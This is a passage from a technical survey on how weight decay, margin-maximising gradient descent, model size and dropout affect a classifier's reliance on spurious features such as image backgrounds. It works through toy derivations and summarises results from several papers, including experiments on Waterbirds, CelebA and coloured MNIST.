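Statisticians have studied a related problem in which every feature may have a real effect on the outcome, but an unobserved common cause distorts the estimated effects. Janzing (2019), in *Causal Regularization*, argued that ridge and L1 penalties can reduce this distortion even with infinite data. In his model, the common cause affects the features and the outcome through randomly chosen coefficients. The distortion then has the same distribution as the error from a small sample, so a method that reduces that error also reduces the distortion. He asked readers not to cite the result without stating its strong assumptions. He also noted that tuning on held-out data is useless for choosing this penalty, because that data contains the same distortion.

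Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning*, found that the best amount of regularisation depends on the direction in which the fitted weights are distorted. If the true effects are half the size of the fitted ones, shrinking moves the weights towards the truth, and causal prediction needs a stronger penalty than ordinary prediction. If the true effects are twice the size of the fitted ones, causal prediction needs a weaker penalty, and the best penalty may be zero or negative. When the fitted weights point at right angles to the true effects, or away from them, the best penalty is infinite, so the model should learn nothing from the data. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, also proved that a negative penalty can be best when the test distribution differs from the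 training distribution.

These results complicate any general advice to regularise more when a correlation might be spurious, because the right amount depends on a relation between the true and fitted weights that usually can't be determined from ordinary training data.

### Many features and a finite training set

The two-feature examples assumed unlimited data. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analysed the case of many features and limited data. In their model, the core features $x$ and the spurious features $s$ are each lists of $d$ numbers, such as the pixels of a boat and the pixels of the sea behind it. The label is a linear function of $x$ plus random noise, so $s$ carries no information about the label beyond what $x$ already provides.

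To measure reliance, they replace the core features with a fresh draw $\tilde{x}$ that has nothing to do with the original example, as if someone had pasted a truck over the boat. They then compute the covariance between the model's output and the original label:

$$C = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(\tilde{x},s),\,y\big).$$

A model that ignores the background has $C=0$, since nothing in its new input relates to the boat. If $C$ is positive, the background alone pushes the output towards "boat". In the two-feature example with an exact core feature, $C$ is 0.9 times the spurious weight, which gives 0.20 at $\lambda=0.1$, 0.25 at $\lambda=1$ and 0.07 at $\lambda=10$.

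The measure also gives a lower bound on out-of-distribution error. If outputs and labels both have mean 0 and variance 1, the mean squared error on data with independent backgrounds is at least $2-2\sqrt{1-C^2}$. For $C=0.6$, the bound is 0.4.

Without regularisation, expected reliance is zero, provided that there are enough examples to determine every weight (at least as many as the $2d$ inputs). The proof takes one line. Let $\theta^*$ be the true weights, which are zero on every spurious feature, $Z$ the matrix of training inputs and $\varepsilon$ the label noise. Least squares gives

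$$\hat\theta = \theta^* + (Z^\top Z)^{-1}Z^\top\varepsilon.$$

The second term is the effect of noise, and it averages to zero. A single training set can still produce some reliance on the spurious feature by chance, but this becomes negligible when the number of inputs is large and there are far more examples than inputs.

With a penalty, the weights no longer split up in this way. Bombari and Mondelli proved that when the number of examples and the number of inputs are both large and of comparable size, reliance is close to

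$$C_\Sigma(\lambda) = \theta^{*\top}\Sigma\,(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}P_s\,\Sigma\,\theta^*,$$

where $P_s$ keeps the spurious coordinates and sets the core ones to zero. The number $\tau$ is an effective penalty, which solves

$$1-\frac{\lambda}{\tau} = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big[(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\Sigma\big].$$

For one feature of each kind, the formula reduces to the calculation above with $\tau$ in place of $\lambda$. Limited data therefore acts like a somewhat stronger penalty. In one of the paper's simulations, with 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, $\tau$ is at most 1.67 times $\lambda$.

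Three upper bounds on $C_\Sigma$ explain its shape. Reliance cannot exceed the strength of the covariance between core and spurious features, so it is zero if they are uncorrelated. It also cannot exceed a constant times $\tau$, which forces it towards zero for small penalties, or a constant divided by $\tau$, which does the same for large ones. So reliance rises from zero and eventually falls. It falls because the penalty shrinks every weight at once, which also makes the model's predictions worse. The fall does not mean that the model relies relatively more on the core features, since the spurious share rises in the two-feature table.

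### Why simple backgrounds attract more weight

The bound for small penalties also depends on two properties of the spurious features. One is how much they vary once the core features are known. If the boat nearly determines the background, little is left over, and reliance can be large. In the two-feature example this leftover variance is $1-0.9^2=0.19$. Experiments on a coloured version of MNIST agreed, with lower reliance at every penalty when the link between colour and digit was weaker. (Unlike the earlier Colored MNIST, this dataset contains only zeros and ones, and the digit itself is the label.)

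The other property is the largest eigenvalue of the spurious features' covariance matrix, which is the variance along the direction in which they vary most. Bombari and Mondelli interpret it as a measure of simplicity. The pixels of a blue background tend to change together, so most of their variance lies along a few directions. Ridge regression shrinks the weights along such directions least. With $\lambda=1$, it keeps 91% of the weight along a direction with variance 10, and 9% along a direction with variance 0.1.

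They tested this on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of boats and trucks, treating the central 22-by-22-pixel square as the core feature and the border around it as the spurious one. They measured reliance on the border by shuffling the central squares among the borders of the test images. Adding random noise to the border spread its variance over more directions, which lowered the largest eigenvalue relative to the total. Reliance on the border fell as the noise increased, with the penalty held at 1.

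This defines the simplicity bias that Shah and colleagues demonstrated more exactly, at least for linear models. A simple spurious feature has concentrated variance, and an L2 penalty leaves its weight largely intact while shrinking the weights on more complex features.

Gradient descent on a linear model also favours directions with high variance, which converge first. In the two-feature example without a penalty, the weights start at zero and reach (0.58, 0.40) when the product of learning rate and number of steps is 1, and (0.93, 0.07) when it is 10, before converging to (1, 0). Stopping early in this example leaves weight on the spurious feature that more training would have removed.

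### The penalty that tuning selects

Bombari and Mondelli proved that ordinary tuning often won't keep weight decay very small, even if decay creates reliance on the spurious feature. When there are more examples than inputs, a small penalty always lowers the in-distribution test loss, because it reduces the effect of label noise. Past some penalty $\lambda_L$, the loss only rises. If the core features are uncorrelated with one another and have equal variance, reliance rises with the penalty at least up to some value $\lambda_C$.

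With enough data, $\lambda_C$ is at least as large as $\lambda_L$, so the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in a range where reliance is positive and still increasing. The proof compares effective penalties. The test loss is already rising by the time $\tau$ reaches the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. Reliance is still rising when $\tau$ equals the smallest leftover variance of the spurious features, which is at least as large as that eigenvalue. In the two-feature example, the eigenvalue is 0.1, the leftover variance is 0.19 and reliance peaks at $\tau = 0.44$, which is the order the proof requires.

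The proof requires at least four examples per input, and can require many more as the features become more correlated. But the pattern seems to appear with less data. The simulations with 1,000 and 2,000 examples had only 1.25 and 2.5 examples per input, yet around $\lambda=0.1$ the test loss was falling while reliance on the spurious feature rose. Reliance peaked at a penalty of roughly 1 on the simulated data and 10 on coloured MNIST.

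Putting weight on spurious features can lower in-distribution loss, which is the measure used for tuning. When noise or a penalty keeps the model from using the core features perfectly, a blue background provides useful extra evidence about whether the object is a boat, as long as test boats also tend to be at sea. In these experiments, easier spurious features led to more reliance on them and lower in-distribution loss, but higher out-of-distribution loss.

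### Wide models without an explicit penalty

A larger model can rely on a spurious feature even when it is trained without weight decay. Bombari and Mondelli showed this for random-features models, which resemble a network with one hidden layer where only the output weights are trained and the first-layer weights stay at their random starting values. Their models had many more hidden units $p$ than training examples, so they could fit the training data exactly.

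Such a model gives nearly the same predictions on new inputs as linear regression with the penalty

$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{2d}{n}\,\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2} + \frac{2d}{\mu_1^2\,p}\,\lambda.$$

Here $\mu_1$ measures the linear part of the activation function, which each hidden unit applies to its input, and $\tilde\mu^2$ measures the nonlinear part. The first term doesn't depend on $\lambda$, so the model behaves like a regularised one even with no explicit penalty.

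Each hidden unit's output is the sum of a linear part and a nonlinear part. The fitted model depends on the training inputs through a matrix that records how similar the hidden units' outputs are for each pair of examples. The linear parts contribute the similarity between the inputs themselves. With many inputs and many hidden units, the nonlinear parts of two different examples are almost unrelated, but each example's nonlinear part is identical to itself. The nonlinear parts therefore add roughly the same constant to every diagonal entry of the matrix, as ridge regression does, and almost nothing elsewhere.

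The nonlinear parts let the model memorise whatever the linear part leaves unexplained in each training example. The linear part then doesn't have to fit the labels exactly, so it can stay small and split its weight between core and spurious features. The memorised part contributes almost nothing on a new example.

A simulation with 20,000 hidden units, 800 inputs and 2,000 examples matched the prediction. With the activation function tanh, the effective penalty at $\lambda=0$ was about 0.05, and the model relied on the spurious features. With a nearly linear activation function, the effective penalty was about 0.005, and the model's reliance on them was close to zero. The formula also implies that more data weakens this built-in penalty, since doubling $n$ halves the first term.

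### Trained networks and the limits of the theory

Bombari and Mondelli then trained both layers of a network with 300 hidden units, using squared loss, on coloured MNIST and on the boats and trucks. At high penalties, reliance on the spurious feature fell, as it had in linear regression. At penalties near zero, the network still relied on it substantially, whereas linear regression would have relied on it hardly at all. A version of coloured MNIST with all ten digits gave similar curves. They also trained a wider network on boats and trucks with artificial changes in brightness and blur that had a 0.95 correlation with the class. As the penalty rose, this network's reliance increased mildly and then decreased. The rise predicted by the theory therefore appears in a trained network, but it can be small compared with the reliance present without weight decay.

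The assumptions limit how far the theorems apply to image classifiers. The linear results require Gaussian inputs, labels that depend linearly on the core features alone, and squared loss, whereas most classifiers train on logistic loss. The equivalence for wide models does not require linear labels, but it needs an odd activation function, which excludes the ReLU used in the trained networks. The theorems also assume that the core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input. When the features share pixels, as colour and digit do, even the true weights can produce a nonzero $C$, because a weight that responds to the digit also responds to the colour. Bombari and Mondelli expect similar behaviour in that setting, and the coloured MNIST experiments support this, but they did not prove it.

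The assumption about labels matters most for the direction of the effect because it rules out the earlier example of a noisy core feature, where the spurious feature improves even the best possible prediction and decay reduces reliance on it. The theorem starts from zero reliance, so it can only show an increase.

Deep networks also learn their own features, and weight decay acts on the layers that learn them as well as on the last layer. Izmailov and colleagues found in 2022 that strong weight decay made the last layer of deep networks rely less on the background in Waterbirds, but did not improve the features that layer uses. The linear theory would suggest that decay increases reliance on the background, because the bird determines the label.

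## In a large network, do small weights favour the shortcut or the intended rule?

A network with enough weights to fit every training photograph can do so by recognising the bird in each one, or by using the background and memorising the exceptions. Weight decay and gradient descent both push the network towards whichever of these solutions has smaller weights.

### Small weights and large margins

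Weight decay favours small weights by design. Gradient descent does so indirectly, through the margin (the output times the true label of +1 or −1). The logistic loss keeps falling as margins grow, so the weights of a linear classifier go on growing after it has fitted every example. Their direction slowly approaches that of the max-margin classifier, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for weights of a given length. Doubling the weights doubles every margin, so this is the same as finding the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. A vanishingly small L2 penalty leads to the same classifier. (Wide models trained on squared loss have a related preference even without a penalty, as Bombari and Mondelli showed for random features.)

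In the simplest case, small weights favour the core feature. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, considered a core feature that equals the label and a spurious feature that is also +1 or −1. If the weights are $w_x$ and $w_s$, the margin is $w_x+w_s$ on majority examples, where the spurious feature matches the label, and $w_x-w_s$ on exceptions, where it doesn't. Both margins must be at least 1, and the smallest weights that achieve this are $w_x=1$ and $w_s=0$. The classifier therefore ignores the spurious feature if the training data contain even one exception.

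But a classifier with only these two inputs has no means of memorising anything.

### The cost of memorising exceptions

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studies a linear model that can fit examples individually. Each example has a noisy core feature, a nearly noise-free spurious feature, and a long list of random numbers unrelated to the label. The squares of an example's random numbers add up to about the same total, $R$, for every example. When the lists are long enough, the lists of different examples are almost at right angles, so the model can put weight along one example's list and change its output on that example while leaving its outputs on the others almost unchanged.

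Raising one example's margin by $m$ in this way adds $m^2/R$ to the sum of squared weights. Suppose the model gives the spurious feature a weight of 1 and ignores the core feature. The majority examples have a margin of about 1. Each of the $k$ exceptions has a margin of −1 and needs another 2, at a cost of $4/R$. The total is about

$$1+\frac{4k}{R}.$$

A model that uses only the core feature also has to memorise examples, because noise gives that feature the wrong sign in some of them (16% if the noise has variance 1). The weights it needs for memorising therefore grow with the size of the whole training set, while a model that uses the shortcut has to memorise only the exceptions, so its weights grow only with their number. When exceptions are rare enough, the model that uses the shortcut has smaller weights.

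Sagawa and colleagues proved that the max-margin classifier then gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong, which is worse than guessing. The theorem requires at least 2,000 majority examples per exception, at least 100 exceptions, a core noise variance of at least 1, and far less noise in the spurious feature. It also requires the random lists to be long but small in total magnitude, so that the classifier can memorise examples but needs large weights to do so.

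Their simulations showed the same pattern under milder conditions, with 3,000 examples of which 90% belonged to the majority groups. The lowest worst-group error was 28.5%, from a model too small to fit all the data, and the largest models had about 55%. Larger models stopped doing worse when the groups were equal in size, or when the spurious feature was either noisy enough relative to the core feature or replaced with pure noise.

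They found the same trend on real images. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks wide enough to fit every training example had errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, a small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and no model that fitted all the training data got below 42.4%. Average error fell as model size increased on both datasets.

However, these networks trained on a reweighted loss that gave every group equal influence. A small network cannot memorise the exceptions, so their extra weight pushes it towards the core feature. A large network can memorise them, and reweighting does not change its max-margin solution. Under standard training, worst-group error was high at every network size, above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds, and stronger L2 penalties did not reduce it. The results therefore do not show that choosing a smaller network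 is enough to avoid a shortcut.

### When the core feature is always right

The toy model assumes that the core feature is noisier than the spurious one. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledged that this need not be true, and in Waterbirds the bird always determines the label.

Nagarajan and colleagues dropped the assumption. In their theory, the core features separate the classes perfectly, and the spurious feature takes only the values $B$ and $-B$. They observed in handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs that a classifier needs larger weights to fit more examples. Their theory assumes this pattern without explaining it, though they suspected that it arises because larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult examples. Fitting only the few exceptions to the shortcut therefore takes smaller weights than fitting all the examples, a gap they call geometric skew.

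The proof compares two weight lengths. $W_{\text{all}}$ is the length of the smallest core-feature weights that give every example a margin of 1. $W_{\text{exc}}$ is the length needed to give the exceptions a margin of 1 while only keeping the other examples on the correct side.

A classifier can give the spurious feature a weight of $1/B$, which adds 1 to the margin on the majority examples and subtracts 1 from it on the exceptions. The core features must then contribute a margin of 2 on the exceptions, so the sum of squared weights is $1/B^2+4W_{\text{exc}}^2$.

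Now suppose that in the smallest classifier the spurious feature contributes only $c<1$ to the majority margins. The core features must supply at least $1-c$ on every example, so the weights have a length of at least $(1-c)W_{\text{all}}$. The smallest classifier cannot be larger than the one just constructed, which gives

$$c \;\ge\; 1-\sqrt{4\left(\frac{W_{\text{exc}}}{W_{\text{all}}}\right)^2+\frac{1}{B^2W_{\text{all}}^2}}.$$

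If fitting the exceptions takes weights a fifth as long as fitting the full dataset does, and $B$ is large, then $c$ is at least about 0.6. Switching the background then lowers the margin by at least about 1.2, enough to misclassify an example whose margin was 1. Nagarajan and colleagues also proved that the spurious feature contributes at most about $W_{\text{all}}/W_{\text{exc}}-1$, which is 0.25 when the exceptions need weights 80% as long.

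This result keeps Sagawa and colleagues' idea that a network uses the shortcut for most examples and treats the exceptions separately. It replaces their assumption that the core feature is noisy with a weaker one, that some examples are harder to classify than others.

### Training that stops before the margins settle

Gradient descent can leave weight on a spurious feature even when the max-margin classifier would give it none. In the example with two features and no noise, the exponential loss, which behaves much like the logistic loss, has an exact solution. If a fraction $p$ of the examples are in the majority groups and the weights start at zero, then after training for time $t$ with very small steps,

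$$w_x+w_s=\ln(1+2pt),\qquad w_x-w_s=\ln\big(1+2(1-p)t\big).$$

With $p=0.95$, the ratio of spurious to core weight is 0.37 at $t=100$, 0.18 at $t=10{,}000$ and 0.11 at $t=1{,}000{,}000$. The spurious weight levels off at about 1.47, so the ratio falls only because the core weight keeps growing. The core weight grows logarithmically because the gradients shrink along with the loss. Nagarajan and colleagues call this effect statistical skew. They proved that the ratio falls in proportion to $1/\ln t$ for a broader class of datasets, and that a stronger correlation slows the fall.

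Weight decay stops the core weight from growing indefinitely, so it acts like early stopping. Adding a penalty of $\lambda(w_x^2+w_s^2)$ to the same loss gives a final ratio of 0.29 at $\lambda=0.001$ and 0.66 at $\lambda=0.1$. As in ridge regression with an exact core feature, more decay means relatively more reliance on the spurious feature.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each training image, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one with a feature that did not, then duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the others by ten to one. Duplicates add no new constraints, so they leave the max-margin solution unchanged. Yet on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, networks trained on the duplicated data lost more accuracy when the spurious feature changed than networks trained without the duplicates.

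### Shortcuts on a larger scale

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that a classifier can favour a shortcut even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly and makes every example equally easy to classify. Each of their examples has a core feature equal to the label, a spurious feature equal to $B$ or $-B$, and random noise in the remaining inputs. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs and $B=10$. The spurious feature matched the label in 90% of the training examples and 10% of the test examples.

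The classifier reached 100% accuracy in training but stayed below 40% on the test data. It got about 90% of new majority examples right and about 30% of new minority examples. A weight of 1 on the core feature would have classified everything correctly.

The larger scale makes the difference. A weight of $1/B$ on the spurious feature gives the majority examples a margin of 1. To memorise the $k$ exceptions, the classifier adds up their noise vectors, each multiplied by its label, and uses a small multiple of the sum as its noise weights. With $d$ inputs, this raises the exceptions' margins by the required 2 and changes the other margins by random amounts of roughly $2\sqrt{k/d}$. The sum of squared weights is then about

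$$\frac{1}{B^2}+\frac{4k}{d}.$$

Puli and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the max-margin classifier very probably relies more on the spurious feature than on the core feature. The result holds when the $k$ exceptions are under a tenth of the $n$ training examples, the number of inputs satisfies $d\ge C_1k\ln(3n)$, and the scale of the spurious feature satisfies $B>C_2\sqrt{d/k}$. In the proof, $C_1$ is in the tens of thousands or more, so the theorem does not cover their own experiment, where the effect appeared with far fewer inputs.

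They revise the earlier accounts in two ways. Their classifier learned the shortcut with fewer weights than training examples, so shortcut learning of this kind does not require an overparameterised model. They also showed that putting some weight on the spurious feature need not cause errors. One classifier used the feature and still got every test example right, because the core feature contributed more to its output.

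Puli and colleagues also tested weight decay directly, with 800 inputs. A penalty of $10^{-8}$ raised test accuracy to about 50% and reduced overfitting to the exceptions, but the classifier still relied on the shortcut. Smaller penalties made little difference, and larger ones gave worse accuracy than no penalty. The researchers attribute this to the spurious feature's larger scale, which an L2 penalty favours, as in ridge regression.

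### Equal margins instead of large ones

A shortcut gives majority examples larger margins than exceptions, unless memorising makes up the difference. Puli and colleagues therefore proposed training the network to give all examples the same margin. They proved that in their linear setting, with fewer input dimensions than training examples, any classifier with equal margins on all training examples uses only the core feature.

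The four "margin control" losses fall as the margin grows up to a threshold and rise beyond it. One is the logistic loss plus a penalty on the squared output. Unlike weight decay, this penalty affects a large weight only if the weight produces a large output.

They tested the losses on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, a set of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups are correlated with the label "toxic". The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over two runs. They chose the settings either by worst-group accuracy or by average accuracy over the two classes, which requires no group labels.

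| Data | Standard, tuned with groups | Margin control, tuned with groups | Standard, tuned without groups | Margin control, tuned without groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% |
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% | 60.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

The gains suggest that the preference for large margins contributes to shortcut learning in real networks, though worst-group accuracy remained well below average accuracy on the usual benchmarks. All these networks also used weight decay, which evidently had not produced the same gains by itself.

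On CelebA, worst-group accuracy under standard training varied by more than 20 points across eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and only two exceeded 60%. The best run used relatively large values of both. Puli and colleagues suggest that large values make training unstable enough to stop the margins from growing, much as their proposed losses do. The two groups had similar losses in that run, which fits this explanation, but the comparison does not separate the effect of weight decay from that of the learning rate.

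### The case for the intended rule

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, take the opposite view, that the intended rule has smaller weights than the shortcut. They assume that a shortcut concentrates its predictive power in a few directions and needs large weights there, while the intended rule spreads its weight over many features. On their account, a network would learn the shortcut first, and weight decay would then gradually push the network towards the intended rule.

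The assumption is plausible when the alternative to the intended rule is pure memorising. In grokking, a network trained on a task such as modular arithmetic first memorises the training answers and much later begins to get new problems right. Memorising $n$ examples with random features incurs a weight penalty of about $n/R$, which can easily exceed the penalty for a general rule. But a network that uses a shortcut has to memorise only the training examples that the shortcut gets wrong.

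Truong and Truong derive the delay before the switch from the rate of shrinkage. Once the training loss is zero, its gradient is zero too, and only weight decay changes the weights. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay $\lambda$, each step multiplies every weight by $1-2\eta\lambda$. If $V_{\text{sc}}$ and $V_{\text{st}}$ are the sums of squared weights for the shortcut and the intended rule, shrinking from one to the other takes about

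$$T\approx\frac{1}{4\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{V_{\text{sc}}}{V_{\text{st}}}$$

steps. Very weak decay should leave the shortcut in place, moderate decay should produce a delayed switch, and strong decay should prevent the network from learning either rule.

The derivation has a gap, because shrinking all the weights by the same factor does not turn one rule into another. In a network of ReLU units without bias terms, it only rescales the outputs and leaves every predicted class unchanged. Any switch between rules has to come from the gradient of the loss, which the derivation sets to zero. The paper is also inconsistent about its main assumption. It formally defines the shortcut as having the larger weights, but assumes the shortcut has the smaller ones when arguing why networks find it first.

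Truong and Truong tested the theory on CIFAR-10 photographs with coloured borders. Each of the ten classes had its own border colour, which appeared on 95% of its training images. They trained a small network for 200 epochs at seven strengths of weight decay and measured accuracy on test images without borders.

| Weight decay | Accuracy without borders | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001–0.01 | 58–69% | Shortcut persists |
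| 0.05–0.3 | 55–58% | Delayed switch |
| 0.5–1.0 | 26–44% | Little learning |

Accuracy was highest where the theory predicts that the shortcut persists. A figure caption in the paper states that accuracy peaked at moderate decay, but these results contradict it. The delay law failed as well: the delay should be proportional to $1/\lambda$, but its correlation with $1/\lambda$ was −0.43. (Accuracy without borders also falls when a network learns less of everything, so the drop at strong decay need not reflect greater reliance on the border.)

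Results from a larger network, ResNet-18, give the theory some support. With batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations, accuracy on images without borders was 73.9% at a weight decay of 0.01, 78.1% at 0.1 and 74.7% at 1.0. Without batch normalisation, the figures were 60.0%, 69.8% and 49.5%. Moderate decay was best in both cases, although each figure comes from a single run. But smaller weights did not reliably mean less reliance on the border. With another form of normalisation, the sum of squared weights fell 67% from its peak, compared with 66% for batch normalisation, yet accuracy was only 50.5%.

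The number of exceptions had a clearer effect. At a weight decay of 0.1, the small network's accuracy on images without borders was 78.2% when the colour matched the class in half the training images, 74.8% when it matched in 80% of them, 58.5% when it matched in 95%, and 10.2%, or chance, when it always matched.

The switch did not appear on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy stayed between 7.2% and 9.3% as weight decay rose from 0.0001 to 1.0. In a CelebA task with smiling as the target and blond hair as the spurious feature, worst-group accuracy fell slightly as decay increased, from 89.1% to 87.0%. Truong and Truong attribute these failures to spurious and core features that are too entangled for the total size of the weights to distinguish them. They introduced this condition to explain where the theory's predictions fail.

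### Which rule needs the smaller weights

The formulas for the cost of memorising show how both sides can be right. Suppose the core feature is +1 or −1 but has the wrong sign in $j$ training examples, and the spurious feature is $B$ or $-B$ with $k$ exceptions. If no example misleads on both features, the sums of squared weights are

$$\text{core feature: } 1+\frac{4j}{R},\qquad \text{shortcut: } \frac{1}{B^2}+\frac{4k}{R}.$$

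The table sets $R=1{,}000$.

| $B$ | Exceptions $k$ | Wrong core features $j$ | Cost of core feature | Cost of shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 50 | 200 | 1.80 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 300 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.21 |

Small weights favour the intended rule when the core and spurious features have equal scales and the core feature predicts the label perfectly. They favour the shortcut when the core feature is noisy, as in Sagawa and colleagues' theory. They also favour the shortcut when the spurious feature has a larger scale, as in Puli and colleagues' experiment, until there are so many exceptions that memorising them requires large weights.

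A classifier can also combine the shortcut with the core rule. Suppose it memorises only the misleading examples. In the combination with the smallest weight penalty, the spurious feature then supplies a fixed share of the margin on each ordinary example. That share equals the core rule's penalty divided by the sum of the two rules' penalties, which is 45%, 60%, 83% and 45% in the four rows. The classifier relies on the spurious feature in every row, but it misclassifies new minority examples with a correct core feature only when the share exceeds half, which happens exactly when the shortcut has the smaller penalty.

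In a deep network, $B$ depends on both the photographs and the features the network learns, so nobody can calculate these penalties from the training data alone. The comparison also assumes that the network fits every example. Once weight decay is strong enough to prevent memorising, the network learns the core feature only if doing so lowers the loss by more than the extra weights add to the penalty.

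## What does dropout do to a spurious feature?

Dropout adds no explicit penalty to the loss, but in linear regression it acts, on average, like a form of weight decay. Each time the network processes a training example, dropout sets each unit or input to zero with probability $q$, independently of the others. It multiplies the survivors by $1/(1-q)$, so each unit keeps the same average value. At test time the network uses every unit, unscaled. (In linear regression, this is equivalent to halving the weights at test time, as Hinton and colleagues did.)

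Dropout discourages units from co-adapting, because a unit's neighbours may be missing. Each unit therefore has to detect something useful in many different contexts. As evidence, Hinton and colleagues showed that a digit network trained with dropout learned features resembling pen strokes, while the features learned without it were difficult to interpret. But a shortcut need not depend on a fragile combination of units. In Waterbirds, a unit that detects water is useful in almost any context, because it predicts the label 95% of the time whatever the other units do.

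### The penalty in linear regression

Let $m_j$ be 1 if training keeps feature $j$ and 0 if it drops it. The model then predicts

$$\sum_j \theta_j x_j\,\frac{m_j}{1-q}.$$

Averaged over the random masks, this equals the ordinary prediction, and its variance is $\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_j\theta_j^2x_j^2$. The average squared error is the squared error of the average prediction plus this variance, so training minimises

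$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y-\textstyle\sum_j\theta_jx_j\big)^2\Big]+\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_j\theta_j^2\,\mathbb{E}[x_j^2].$$

If every feature has mean 0 and variance 1, this is ridge regression with $\lambda=q/(1-q)$. For the earlier example, where the core feature fixes the label and has a correlation of 0.9 with the spurious feature, the weights are:

| Drop rate $q$ | Equivalent $\lambda$ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious share of total weight |
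|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.709 | 0.236 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.585 | 0.299 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.373 | 0.282 | 43% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.173 | 0.149 | 46% |

So dropout spreads weight over both features, although the core feature alone would give perfect predictions. With $q=0.5$, a quarter of the presentations contain both features, a quarter only the core feature (the bird), a quarter only the spurious one (the background), and a quarter neither. When only the background is visible, it is the best available evidence about the bird. The model uses the same two weights in all four cases, so the background gets some weight even when the bird is visible.

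Li, Schmidt-Hieber and Wu (2024), in *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models*, give a formula that leads to the same weights. In it, dropout multiplies the covariance between any two features by $1-q$ and leaves each feature's covariance with the label alone. With $q=0.5$, the model trains as if the correlation between bird and background were 0.45 instead of 0.9. That correlation is exactly what it needs to work out that the background adds nothing. (The match with ridge regression holds on average. Li and colleagues cite a proof that, at a fixed learning rate, the random masks often leave noise in the weights that never dies out.)

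As $q$ approaches 1, dropout rarely keeps any two features together, and each feature's weight becomes proportional to the weight it would get as the only input. Hinton and colleagues compared this extreme to naive Bayes, which trains each feature separately and then combines the predictions.

Like weight decay, dropout can also reduce reliance on the spurious feature when that feature is the better predictor. In the earlier example with a noisy core feature, dropout with $q=0.5$ cuts the spurious weight from 0.667 to 0.333 and leaves the core weight at 0.167. This reduces the error when the correlation breaks from 1.278 to 0.861.

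### The scale of a feature

Unlike weight decay, dropout gives no advantage to a feature with larger values. If a change of units makes a feature's values ten times smaller, its weight has to be ten times larger to have the same effect, but $\theta_j^2\,\mathbb{E}[x_j^2]$ does not change. Under weight decay, the same change of units cut the spurious feature's effect from 0.225 to 0.008. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) describes dropout in linear regression as ridge regression after rescaling every feature to the same size.

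Helmbold and Long (2016), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, proved that this holds for deep ReLU networks too. The networks with the lowest average loss under dropout fit the data equally well however the inputs are scaled, which is not true of weight decay. Dropout should therefore reduce the advantage of a shortcut feature with large values, like the one Puli and colleagues constructed. It may not remove that advantage entirely, because the theorem covers only the networks that minimise the loss, and Helmbold and Long note that the scale of the inputs still affects gradient descent.

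Ignoring scale can also hurt dropout's performance. In the example with a noisy core feature, weight decay favours the core feature because it has the larger variance. When the correlation breaks, dropout's lowest error at any drop rate is about 0.84, compared with 0.77 for weight decay.

### Rare features and confident predictions

In classification, the penalty also depends on the model's predictions. For logistic regression, Wager and colleagues derived the approximation

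$$\frac{q}{2(1-q)}\sum_i\sum_j \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\,x_{ij}^2\,\theta_j^2,$$

where $x_{ij}$ is feature $j$ in example $i$ and $\hat p_i$ is the predicted probability of one of the two classes. The factor $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$ is 0.25 for an undecided prediction and about 0.01 for one made with 99% confidence. A weight therefore costs little if the model is confident whenever the feature is present, and nothing in examples where the feature is zero.

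Dropout favours features that are rare but informative. Wager and colleagues simulated 75 training examples with 50 informative features, each present 4% of the time, and 1,000 uninformative ones that were always present. On test examples with at least one informative feature present, logistic regression reached 73% accuracy with dropout and 66% with an L2 penalty. They add that dropout favours rare features only when they combine with others to produce confident predictions.

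A rare feature may also be spurious, like the patterns that Yang and colleagues planted in a few training images. In the earlier model with one weight, where a weight of 1 fits the examples that contain the pattern, dropout on the inputs minimises

$$p(1-w)^2+\frac{q}{1-q}\,p\,w^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad w=1-q.$$

The frequency $p$ cancels. With $q=0.5$, the weight is 0.5 whether the pattern appears in half the images or in 3 of 60,000. Weight decay, at the strength used in the earlier calculation, reduced the weight on the rarer pattern to about 0.05. So, at least in this model, dropout lacks weight decay's stronger effect on rare patterns.

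The penalty in these models does not depend on the labels, so it can't distinguish a feature that defines the label from one that is only correlated with it.

### One strong feature or many weak ones

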